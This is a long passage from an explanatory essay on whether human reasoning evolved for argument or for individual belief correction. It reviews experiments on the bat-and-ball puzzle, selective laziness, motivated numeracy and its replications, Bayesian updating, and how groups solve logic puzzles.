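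Mascarenhas makes the same point about an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman with a history of student activism, and about 85 per cent of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people were judging how typical the woman seemed, not how probable each description was. Their explanation concerns a quick intuition and does not cover how people find or judge reasons. Mascarenhas thinks that such theories can be correct even if Mercier and Sperber are right about reasoning, and that these intuitions may well exist to help individuals decide.

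Mascarenhas objects that a theory of intuition need not explain deliberation. Mercier and Sperber answer that they never denied this. They were criticizing the claim by Kahneman and others that slow, deliberate thinking exists mainly to correct intuitive mistakes. Mascarenhas is right about theories of intuition, but his objection does not answer their criticism of that claim.

If people who choose E and 4 in Wason's puzzle are following an intuition, their initial mistake is weak evidence about what reasoning is for, though we can still ask why reasoning did not correct it. Mascarenhas suspects that both intuition and reasoning are involved, partly because no answer immediately seems right to him and he starts deliberating at once.

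### How biased reasoning might help the reasoner

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that inventing reasons for one's actions can be useful even if nobody else hears them. People act partly from instinct, habit and social custom, which can contain useful information they have never put into words. People plan by working out what to do from their beliefs and desires. When they rationalise, they reverse this process, starting with what they did and working out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible.

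Suppose a woman has always avoided a certain beach at dusk because her parents did. When she wonders why, she decides it must be because the tide comes in fast. She had never thought about the tide before, so that was not her reason. But the custom may have survived because the tide used to trap people there, so she could be right about the beach. She can now use her explanation to plan, by visiting at low tide and taking care on similar beaches.

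People sometimes act on habit or instinct and come up with a reason afterwards. Mercier and Sperber argue that such a reason is mainly useful for justifying oneself to other people, while Cushman argues that it makes information from the habit or instinct available for later decisions. Cushman's account works only if habits and instincts are often sensible. Someone who explains a prejudice in the same way will end up with a false belief and more confidence in it.

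The philosopher Uwe Peters, in *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?* (2020), proposes that confirmation bias helps people make their beliefs about one another come true. Suppose a teacher believes that a quiet pupil is talented. She notices his good work, makes excuses for the rest and gives him harder problems. He gains confidence and improves. A teacher who weighed the early evidence evenly might have given up on him. The same process can harm a pupil whose teacher expects little of him, but the bias could still have evolved if it helped the people who had it.

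Peters explains why confirmation bias might be useful even when no one is arguing. The explanation fits beliefs about people better than beliefs about the weather, because expectations can influence people but not the weather. Peters could say that evolution produced a general bias because it helped in dealing with people more than it did harm elsewhere, but this would need evidence.

*What is the function of reasoning?*, a summary of two draft papers, raises a more general difficulty for Mercier and Sperber. Someone who wants to persuade others also has a reason to prepare for objections, so Mercier and Sperber have to add that waiting for them takes less effort. Their explanation depends mostly on this extra assumption, and defenders of other functions can make a similar one. Wald and Smith can say that leaving objections to others helps a group reach the truth efficiently. Someone who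 thinks reasoning evolved for private use can say that recalling the grounds for a belief is a quick way to test it.

The second draft uses studies of hunter-gatherers to argue that reasoning served the individual reasoner by helping them apply rules from stories to new problems. For instance, a hunter who had heard that antelope gather at water in the dry season could work out where to look in an unfamiliar valley. This account is close to the traditional view, except that culture supplies many of the premises.

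### Testing claims about the distant past

Arguments leave no fossils that could show why reasoning evolved. Mercier and Sperber note that biologists can test some evolutionary claims with genetic data or differences in reproductive success, but their own case rests on how well present-day reasoning fits its supposed function. Several functions may fit equally well, and a trait's function can also change. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, but someone who closely studied a modern wing might conclude that feathers evolved only for flight.

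Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, explains that he and Sperber wrote so much about poor decisions because both their theory and the traditional view, that reasoning evolved to help people think alone, predict good ones. Poor choices that are easy to justify count against the traditional view. They are much weaker evidence for Mercier and Sperber's account over Wald and Smith's, because Wald and Smith also expect people to reason badly alone.

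Mercier and Sperber suggest further tests of whether the search for reasons causes a particular mistake. If it does, people should make the mistake more often when they have to justify their choice and less often when they are distracted, and other animals should not make it at all. The last prediction may be a problem for their account. In 2002 Sharoni Shafir and colleagues reported that adding a third option could change which of two others honeybees and grey jays preferred, much as the overpriced beer does with people. Bees do not look for reasons, so the pattern alone is not evidence of reasoning, although it may have a different cause in people.

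Evidence about myside bias could be more decisive. Mercier and Sperber accept that their hypothesis would be weaker if the bias turned out to affect perception and memory as much as reasoning, because it would no longer look like a special feature of an ability to argue. On Peters's account, the bias should be stronger for beliefs that people can make true, such as a teacher's belief about a pupil, than for equally important beliefs that they cannot influence. Cushman's account could be tested by checking whether people who privately make up reasons for a good habit later do better in new situations than people who just follow it.

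Experiments could also vary trust and common interest separately. If reasoning mainly helps people overcome mistrust, they should give more and better reasons to a partner who doubts them than to one who trusts them. If it mainly helps them plan together, they should give reasons to trusted partners too, and should argue less one-sidedly when a bad plan would hurt everyone. In a related experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Jing Shao and Mercier, people rated equally strong arguments about the same whether they trusted or distrusted the source. This counts against the idea that people judge reasons as signs of who is on their side, though someone can privately find an opponent's argument good and still reject it in public.

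Results like these would show what reasoning does well today. Wald and Smith think such results could not easily show which function came first, so they appeal to the lives of early hunter-gatherers. Archaeologists can help test their claims about those lives. For example, stone tools found far from the source of the stone can be evidence that distant groups met, and frequent contact with strangers would have made Jim's problem with Sally more common than Wald and Smith suppose. The tools cannot show whether the people who met gave each other reasons.

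## Whether thinking alone corrects mistakes or defends first opinions

Psychologists have often studied how people work through problems alone. If reasoning exists to improve a person's own beliefs, people who stop to think should often catch their mistakes, but if it exists mainly for exchanging arguments, they should mostly find support for their first opinion.

Mercier and Sperber describe the individual view as the majority view in psychology and find it in the work of Kahneman, Stanovich and Jonathan Evans. Evans and David Over wrote in 1996 that deliberate reasoning allows people to deal with novelty and anticipate the future. Mercier and Sperber reply that any kind of learning does that, and that reasoning can also introduce mistakes. They doubt that correcting an occasional intuition explains why people have an ability that takes so much effort. The dispute therefore depends largely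 on how often people thinking alone correct their own mistakes.

### The bat and the ball

Dual-process theory divides thinking into intuition (System 1), which is fast and effortless, and deliberation (System 2), which is slow and demanding. In the standard version, people rely on intuition by default and deliberate only when something seems to require it. Because deliberation is hard work, they often avoid it.

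The usual illustration is the puzzle that Mascarenhas used, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05.

The ball costs five cents. People who say ten cents seem to have solved x + 1.00 = 1.10 instead, as if the bat cost a dollar. Kahneman and Shane Frederick thought the sum of $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents", and ten cents seems about the right price for the ball. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes a passage in which they took the many errors on such an easy problem as a sign of how lightly System 2 monitors System 1.

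On this account, people who answer correctly also think of ten cents at first, but then check it and change their minds.

### Evidence that thinking helps

People who solve such puzzles tend to take longer over them than people who give the tempting answer, and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, lists these findings among the traditional evidence for dual-process theory. They are only correlations, and someone who is good at algebra may also be careful. A better test is to make thinking difficult, by giving people very little time or having them remember something while they work. When Lawson, Larrick and Soll did this in 2020 with a wide range of puzzles, accuracy fell from 62 to 52 per cent. So thinking helped, but people still got about half the answers right when they had little opportunity to think.

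In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied how people reason about something more contentious than the price of a ball. They asked Americans to judge the accuracy of true and false news headlines and to take the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles that includes the bat-and-ball problem. People with higher scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their own politics. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for false news more from laziness than from bias.

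This was also a correlation, but Bago, Rand and Pennycook followed it with an experiment in 2020. Participants judged headlines quickly while holding a pattern in memory, then judged them again with no time limit. With time to think, they believed fewer false headlines, while their belief in true ones hardly changed. If people had used the extra time to defend their side, supporters of the two parties should have moved further apart, but they did not.

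Mercier and Sperber could answer that a headline is a message from a stranger, and that they expect people to screen such messages well. But they expect people to be strict mainly with messages they disagree with. A Democrat who rethinks a story she welcomed and rejects it has corrected herself without anyone arguing with her.

### When the right answer comes first

In 2011 Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a method that shows when people reach the right answer. Participants answer each problem twice. In the version that De Neys and his colleagues use for the bat-and-ball problem, participants first memorize a small grid with four crosses. They then have eight seconds to read the problem and type an answer, whereas people without a time limit typically need more than 30 seconds to solve it. After picking out the grid from four alternatives, participants see the problem again and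 can take as long as they like.

*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem in which people who ended with the right answer, five cents, had often given it the first time. If correct answers come from correcting a first mistake, most of these people should have begun with the common wrong answer, ten cents.

Most people still find the problem hard. *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021) reports results for four groups of participants who had not yet had any help. In each group, the first and second answers were both wrong on more than 80 per cent of the problems. Both were right on 5 to 12 per cent, and participants corrected a wrong first answer on 1 to 8 per cent. In one group, corrections were slightly more common than answers that were right from the start.

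These results weaken the view that thinking corrects mistaken first answers. Many of the people who get the answer right were right from the start, and most of those who start with a wrong answer still get it wrong after thinking. De Neys says that deliberation sometimes replaces a wrong answer with the right one, but that this is the exception.

De Neys acknowledges that some people may still manage to deliberate within eight seconds, and dual-process theory gives no time limit below which thinking must be intuitive. Shorter deadlines and harder memory tasks have typically left the results unchanged, which makes such deliberation less likely but cannot rule it out.

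The findings may help with a logical difficulty in dual-process theory, which has to explain how people know when to check an intuition. If they deliberate whenever their intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one, they must already have deliberated to detect the conflict. The difficulty disappears if people have a faint correct intuition alongside the wrong one, because the clash between the two could prompt them to think. People who fall for such puzzles do tend to be slower and less confident than they are on similar puzzles without a trap. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports a similar result for the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, forgetting that it was Noah. Those who missed the error were less confident, even when they had little chance to deliberate.

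Correct intuitions presumably come from practice. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) report in *The smart intuitor* that people with greater cognitive capacity do better on these problems more because their first answers are right than because they are good at correcting wrong ones. Boissin and colleagues showed that practice can be brief. They told one group that the ball costs five cents and that a ten-cent ball would bring the total to $1.20, and gave similar explanations for two other versions of the problem. In their second study, this raised the share of correct final answers by 47 percentage points and the share of correct first answers, given under pressure, by 46. After training, participants were right both times on 52 per cent of the problems and corrected themselves on only 10 per cent. In a third study, the improvement was still there two months later.

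These participants improved after somebody else gave them a short argument and they accepted it, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. They did not find their own mistake, so their higher scores don't show that people can learn to correct themselves. A comparison group worked on the same problems without the argument, and their final answers improved by only 6 points.

### Defending a first answer

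Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies, mostly about the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants. Many people kept their first answer even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Meyer told CUHK Business School that first conclusions "can be very sticky", even when people have reached them with very little thought. This is a problem for the view that reasoning exists to correct intuitions. It is also a problem for Mercier and Sperber, because they expect people to recognise a good argument when someone offers them one, and the arithmetic was a good argument.

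People also give weak, one-sided reasons for their opinions. In 1985 David Perkins found that many arguments for opinions on social questions made only what he called "superficial sense". For a 1991 book, Deanna Kuhn asked people questions such as why prisoners return to crime after their release. Many explained how their theory might work but offered no evidence that it was true. Also in 1991, Perkins and colleagues reported that people with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side but hardly any more for the other side.

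Such studies do not show whether people are unable to see the weakness of their reasons or simply don't look for it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) found a way to separate the two. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to write a reason for each answer they chose. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside another participant's answer and reason, and could change their minds.

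On one of the five problems, the experimenters presented each participant's own answer and argument as somebody else's. A woman who had chosen B, for example, would be told that she had chosen D and that somebody else had chosen B. When the experimenters later explained the trick, 47 per cent of participants said they had not noticed it. Of these, 56 per cent had rejected their own argument. The rate was 66 per cent among those whose original answer was wrong, but only 41 per cent among those whose original answer was right.

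In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer, then wrote a reason for it and could revise it. Writing a reason did almost nothing to help them separate right answers from wrong ones. They changed 13 per cent of their right answers and 17 per cent of their wrong ones, too small a difference to mean much. They then saw their own reasons presented as someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected 69 per cent of their reasons for wrong answers and 43 per cent of their reasons for right ones. Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness. People can find the flaws in their own arguments, but they make the effort only when they think the arguments belong to someone they disagree with.

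Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that the people included in the analysis may not have been paying much attention, since it left out everyone who noticed the switch, and those people had tended to do better on the problems. That could be true of some participants, but people answering carelessly would not have rejected bad arguments so much more often than good ones.

Another limitation of the design is that the switch presented the woman's argument as somebody else's and also gave her a new answer as her own. If her original answer was wrong, the new one was right. She may have kept the new answer because it looked right when she saw it again, without examining the argument against it. A version in which people judged only the strength of the argument, with no answer of their own on the screen, would settle this.

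### Politics and arithmetic

People may have a stronger motive to defend a political opinion than an answer to a logic problem. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, quoted in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously fitting one's assessment of facts to some goal other than finding the truth. He thinks that goal is often to stay in good standing with one's group. One citizen's opinion about gun laws will not change the crime rate, but she could lose friends if her group disagrees with it.

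Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this idea on 1,111 American adults. Each participant saw a table of results from an invented study and had to say what it showed. For some, the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives numbers that show why such tables are hard to read:

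| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with gun control, or 25 per cent, and in 21 of the 128 cities without it, or 16 per cent, so the cities with gun control did better. People can easily conclude that gun control increases crime if they compare only the numbers of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, and overlook that many more cities had gun control.

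Overall, 59 per cent of Kahan's participants chose the wrong answer. Numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a readiness to use it, helped with the skin-cream problem, which about 75 per cent of the most numerate tenth got right. Only 57 per cent of that tenth got the gun problem right. Kahan and colleagues estimated from a model fitted to the results that people whose politics favoured the correct answer were more likely to choose it than people whose politics favoured the wrong one. The gap was 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the more numerate.

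Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people accept a first impression they like but work through the numbers when they don't like it. Trouche and colleagues found much the same selective effort, though Kahan explains it by loyalty to a group. Kahan's result implied that better education in statistics could make political disagreements worse.

The finding that numerate people are more biased has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, report that one independent team, in Australia, reproduced it, while six failed to and three got mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that politics affected how people read the data, but did not find more bias among numerate people. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Active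 Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, found much the same when they asked about immigration policy.

Kahan had blamed such failures on small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers and covered five subjects, including guns, health care and taxes. Participants were 9 points more likely to get the right answer when that answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On guns, the subject of the original study, the pattern was if anything reversed, as people with below-average numeracy showed a large political bias and the rest showed almost none.

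The best available evidence supports half of Kahan's claim. People do interpret figures in favour of their own side, but being good with numbers makes them more accurate without making them more partisan. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found that people's attitudes affected how they judged evidence, but its data were inconclusive about whether numeracy changed the size of this bias.

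### The same evidence and different beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2021 that some of what looks like motivated reasoning could be ordinary learning by people who start from different beliefs. Democrats and Republicans differ not only in their loyalties but in what they already think is true about guns, and a sensible person judges new evidence partly by what she already knows. Most people would believe a friend who reported seeing a fox in the garden, but would doubt the same friend's report of a tiger.

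Bayes's rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how far this can go. Suppose Ruth and Tom read a study reporting that a gun ban cut crime. Before reading it, Ruth thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the ban worked, and Tom thought there was a 20 per cent chance. They know nothing about the researchers, so both give the study a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. For simplicity, assume that a reliable study always finds the truth and an unreliable one is no more accurate than a coin toss.

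Tom can imagine 100 such studies. By his lights, they divide like this:

- In 20 of them the ban worked. Ten of these studies are reliable and all report that it worked. Ten are unreliable, and five of those report that it worked.
- In 80 of them the ban did not work. Forty of these studies are reliable and report that it failed. Forty are unreliable, and 20 of those report that it worked.

Of the 35 studies that report that the ban worked, 15 are correct, so Tom should now think it 43 per cent likely that the ban worked. Only 10 of the 35 are reliable, so he should put the chance that this study is reliable at 29 per cent.

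Ruth starts out 80 per cent confident that the ban worked. Out of 100 cases, the same calculation gives 65 studies that report success, of which 60 are correct and 40 are reliable. She should therefore become 92 per cent confident that the ban worked and 62 per cent confident that the study is reliable.

Ruth and Tom have both moved towards what the study found. The odds that the ban worked have tripled for each of them, from 4:1 to 12:1 for Ruth and from 1:4 to 3:4 for Tom. Yet Ruth now thinks the study is probably sound and Tom thinks it probably isn't. Anyone who asked them only about the study's quality would conclude that each was defending a side. Some of the supporters and opponents of the death penalty who criticised studies they disliked may have been doing what Tom did.

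Under these assumptions, the Bayesian reading cannot justify Tom if he reads the study and becomes more certain that the ban failed. It also fits Kahan's task less well than Tom's case, because Kahan asked people what the table showed, not whether gun bans work. Someone who doubts a result can still read a table correctly. But earlier beliefs could affect the answer indirectly if people check their arithmetic more carefully when the result surprises them.

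Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of beliefs from that of political loyalty by asking participants beforehand what they thought. People were 6 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer matched their earlier beliefs. With those beliefs taken into account, they were still 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. So earlier beliefs matter but do not seem to explain the whole bias. Survey questions measure beliefs only roughly, though, so part of the remaining 8 points might come from beliefs the survey missed.

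Even if Tom updated as a perfect Bayesian, he might still be at fault for the 20 per cent he started with. If he arrived at it by collecting reasons on one side for years, it was already biased before he opened the study.

### What tells the two views apart

Much of this evidence fits both views. Mercier and Sperber never claimed that thinking makes people worse at puzzles, so they can accept that reflective people are more accurate and that time pressure lowers scores. Mercier also accepts that people thinking alone sometimes give up a belief because they can't find a good enough reason for it. The political bias in reading tables also fits both views, since it could come from an ability that evolved for argument, from loyalty distorting an ability meant for finding the truth, or partly from different starting beliefs.

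The two-response experiments count against one version of the individual view, on which deliberation exists mainly to correct intuitions. They do little to support the argumentative theory, because Mercier and Sperber's theory is about intuitions that one thing is a good reason for another, not intuitions such as that the ball costs five cents. A defender of the individual view could also say that solitary thinking helps earlier, by building habits that later produce right answers immediately. Boissin and colleagues mention a few people who, after several attempts with no explanation, suddenly saw how to solve such problems and from then on tended to get them right immediately.

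The news headline experiment favours the individual view, because people became more accurate about stories that suited them without anyone there to object. Selective laziness favours the argumentative theory, which predicted it. If reasoning existed to improve one's own beliefs, writing down a reason would be a good time to check it, but people in the second experiment by Trouche and colleagues gained nothing from writing down their reasons.

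The individual view can still explain that result. Checking takes effort, so it makes sense to check where a mistake is likely. Someone else's different answer is a warning, because at least one of the two people must be wrong, and a person reasoning alone gets no such warning. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling people that one of their answers is probably wrong, without showing them anyone else's answer or argument. If they then found the flaws in their own reasons as readily as Trouche's participants did when they believed the reasons were a stranger's, they had missed those flaws earlier because they had no warning, rather than because they had no opponent.

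## Whether groups that argue find the truth

If people miss the flaws in their own reasons because nobody is there to point them out, they should do much better when they talk a problem over, and on Wason's card puzzle they do. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to college students, some working alone and others in groups of five or six. In some of the groups, members first answered on their own. Trouche, Sander and Mercier report in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* that 70 to 80 per cent of participants solved the puzzle in groups, compared with 10 to 20 per cent alone.

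The students seem to have responded to arguments rather than simply followed whoever spoke up. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) reports that transcripts of such discussions show people exchanging arguments and changing their minds only when they hear good ones. For instance, someone who wants to turn over the 4 might have to answer the objection that nothing on its back could break the rule.

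### How often groups should succeed

Suppose that anyone who solves the puzzle can always persuade the rest of the group. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". A group then fails only if all its members would have failed alone. If each member succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a group of n succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The answer depends heavily on p:

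| Success rate alone | Group of five | Group of six |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 47% |
| 20% | 67% | 74% |

Real groups did far better than the model predicts if one person in ten solves the puzzle alone, but only slightly better if one in five does. So the overall success rate cannot show whether groups do more than adopt their best member's answer.

Groups in which nobody started with the answer are more informative, because the model predicts that they will always fail. Massolo and Traversi note in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* that some such groups succeeded in Moshman and Geil's study and in a later Japanese study of the same puzzle.

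One explanation is that group members combine parts of the solution. Mercier and Sperber told Prosocial World (2018) that when different people have bits of the best solution, they "manage to stitch them together". In the card puzzle, one person may see that the 4 is useless and another that the 7 matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these insights occurs independently to 30 per cent of people. Only 9 per cent of people working alone will have both. In a group of five, the chance that at least one member has a given insight is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, so the chance that the group has both is about 69 per cent. In a group of six it is 78 per cent. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the example requires only that members recognise a good point when they hear it, not that anyone is especially good at arguing.

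Perhaps groups do better only because discussion makes their members think for longer, or because disagreement warns them to check their work.

### Arguments and confidence

Another possibility is that people follow the most confident member, who is often right. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs worked on easy math problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 pairs adopted it when it was wrong.

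To remove the influence of confidence, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles, including the bat and ball, and then showed them printed arguments from earlier participants. The arguments carried no tone of voice and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious". Students switched answers in 18 of the 40 cases where they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where the reverse was true.

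A second experiment used another puzzle, in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 62 changed their minds after reading this argument and could explain why. The more confident half were no less likely to switch.

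To test whether people had liked the argument because it sounded clever, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. This made "cannot be determined" the correct answer and the same argument invalid. The argument persuaded only one of the 26 people who had the right answer.

Swiss students then discussed the original version in groups of three to five. Twenty-two per cent had solved it alone, and 63 per cent gave the right answer after the discussion. In all 11 groups that included someone with the right answer, that answer won. In five of these groups, one person persuaded others who had all agreed on the wrong answer, and in four, someone with a wrong answer had been the most confident. (Trouche and colleagues left out a group that had rejected the right answer because widowed people might count as neither married nor unmarried.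 This was a reasonable decision, but it makes the record look a little cleaner than it was.)

For groups of four and p = 0.22, the formula predicts a success rate of 63 per cent, exactly the rate observed. The match is partly luck, because only half the groups had a member who had already solved the puzzle, fewer than the formula predicts, and three groups without one raised the rate to 63 per cent by solving it during the discussion.

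Many of the students had also understood the answer. All of them later worked alone on two new puzzles of the same kind. The answer to one was "cannot be determined", so nobody could get both right by always saying yes. Of the 55 students from successful groups, 31 solved both.

### How a right answer spreads

Claidière and colleagues tested whether people who have just been convinced can convince others. They gave the bat-and-ball and Linda puzzles to 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 classes of about 19. The students first worked alone and wrote down an answer five times, at intervals of about a minute. In six classes they then discussed the puzzle with their neighbours. In the other six they could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk.

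In classes where students could talk, the right answer spread quickly, even when only 2 of 14 students began with it. In the silent classes, right answers increased no faster than they had when everyone was working alone. In one class that discussed a puzzle, nobody had the right answer at the start, and the class never found it.

The silent classes help to explain why people overlook their own mistakes. If people only needed a warning that they might be wrong, seeing a neighbour's different answer should have made them check their own, but it had little effect. In an online experiment, Claidière and colleagues told some participants only that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had disagreed with them, and none changed their minds. When other participants also read an argument for each answer, 62 per cent of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer if the majority supported it,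 and 47 per cent did so if the majority opposed it. A defender of the individual view could say that other people's answers are a weak warning to someone who feels certain, as most of these participants did, but arguments still changed many of their minds.

Authority had more effect than the number of people who held a view. When the experimenters told people the right answer without an argument, 39 per cent of those who had been wrong accepted it. When they added an argument, 78 per cent did. Of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone, only 7 could give a complete argument for it, so most of them would have had little to offer someone they tried to convince. Of the 40 who had also read an argument, 25 could give a complete one.

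Mercier (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, reports a similar difficulty in the United States and Japan. Most participants adopted an expert's answer after seeing for themselves that the expert was reliable. But when they tried to pass the answer on, only a minority mentioned the expertise.

People pass on an argument more successfully when they have understood it. Claidière and colleagues set up chains of eight generations, in which each participant read an argument about Linda and then wrote their own for someone in the next generation. The arguments convinced as many people at the end of the chains as at the beginning. People were reconstructing the argument rather than copying it. In a separate test, some participants read only a fragment, such as a remark that Linda's marital status made no difference. Of the 26 people whom the fragments convinced, 18 wrote out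 the whole argument.

The experimenters passed on only complete and correct arguments, however, so the chains do not show how often an argument would have died out. Claidière and colleagues used a simulation to estimate this. In a simplified version, 10 per cent of each generation find the answer themselves. Everyone else hears one argument from the previous generation, and a correct one convinces them with probability e. The share of people who have the right argument, x, then settles where

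x = 0.1 + 0.9ex.

If e is 0.5, x is 18 per cent. If people hear three arguments each, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − x)³, which is the "truth wins" formula again. Substituting this for x on the right-hand side raises x to about 49 per cent. So an argument that convinces only half the people who hear it can still spread widely if people hear it from several others.

### Small debates in a large crowd

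Some questions have a right answer that nobody can prove in conversation, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. One way to answer them is to average many people's guesses. If the guesses are too high or too low by b on average, and vary around their average with variance v, the average of n independent guesses has an expected squared error of

b² + v/n.

A bigger crowd reduces the error from scatter in individual guesses (v/n) but not the error from the bias they share (b²). Discussion might increase the error, because people copy one another and their guesses are no longer independent.

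*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 5,180 people at a public event. A speaker asked eight questions and gave people 20 seconds to answer each alone. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight alone again. The average of four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers.

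With 1,400 guesses, v/n is close to zero, so nearly all the remaining error is bias that people share, and the groups must have reduced it. Suppose individuals guess 50 metres too low on average, while groups guess 20 metres too low, with a standard deviation of 40 metres. The average of four group answers then has an expected squared error of 20² + 40²/4 = 800, or an error of about 28 metres. Averaging individual guesses would leave an error of at least 50 metres, however many people guessed.

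A second chance to answer does not explain the improvement. On the four questions that the groups had not discussed, averaging the second answers reduced the error by less than 3 per cent. Navajas and colleagues also tried seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, such as taking the middle one or giving more weight to confident people, and the real groups did better than all of them. In a repeat of the experiment with 100 people, participants were most inclined to say that they had shared arguments and reasoned together, though people are not always right about how they reached a decision.

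### Children and other countries

Adults might benefit from arguing only because they have learned how to do it, so the argumentative theory needs evidence from children. Mercier (2011) claims in *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children* that children benefit from reasoning together from a very early age.

Trouche and colleagues tested 151 French pupils aged about ten. In one problem, the pupils had to work out how many books Julie has on her shelf if her favourite is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. The right answer is 76, because the tempting answer, 77, counts her favourite book twice. Thirteen per cent of the pupils solved the problem alone, and 61 per cent solved it after discussing it. Eight of the nine groups in which somebody had the right answer settled on it. Pupils who had heard the right answer in their group then did about as well on a new version of the problem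 as pupils to whom the experimenter had explained the answer.

Massolo and Traversi report that studies in Japan also found that discussion improves reasoning, and they found the same in Argentina. Yet people seem to underestimate this benefit. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked American, Indian and Japanese participants, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to estimate how much discussion helps with Wason's puzzle. Every sample guessed too low, and people did so even after solving the puzzle in groups themselves.

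All these countries have mass schooling, so the studies cannot show how much of the benefit comes from education. The research on young Maya children partly addresses this, but those children judged simple arguments and did not solve problems together.

### When the better argument loses

The French pupils had more trouble with a problem about a stamp collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He has paid €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. Many pupils said €10, perhaps because he seems to lose €10 by buying back for €80 what he had sold for €70. Only 8 of the 13 groups in which someone had the right answer adopted it, and the most confident pupils often got their way. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the pupils who had the right answer but failed to persuade their group could do the sum but could not explain what was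 wrong with the tempting answer.

So a person who has the right answer will convince the group only if they are able and willing to show why it is right, and the others know enough to follow. But in research by Aramovich and Larson, participants who were alone in having the right answer, and were not very confident, tended to keep it to themselves.

In a study by Levin and Druyan, discussion made 13-year-olds worse at a physics problem. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which they had probably never learned. Trouche and colleagues think the children with the wrong answer may have had the better arguments, given what the group knew. If so, a group can reason sensibly together and still become more convinced of something false.

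How groups reach an answer also depends on whether people care about the conclusion. Massolo and Traversi asked students to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, even though roses are flowers. Groups did better than individuals on arguments about ordinary facts (78 per cent correct against 71) and about abortion (77 against 67). "Truth wins" best described how groups decided about the factual arguments, but on abortion they more often followed the majority. Massolo and Traversi suggest that students were trying to persuade one another about abortion instead of discussing the logic, but they call this highly speculative.

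Their figures are another reason for caution. When only one member had been right, the group reached the right answer 27 per cent of the time on factual arguments and 41 per cent of the time on abortion, so being alone was a disadvantage on both subjects. Half of those who guess between two answers will be right, but they will have no argument to offer.

When the members of a group already agree, Mercier expects arguments for the shared opinion to pile up without anyone examining them, so the members may become more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this tendency the "law of group polarization", and *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* (Landemore and Mercier, 2012) applies the argumentative theory to it.

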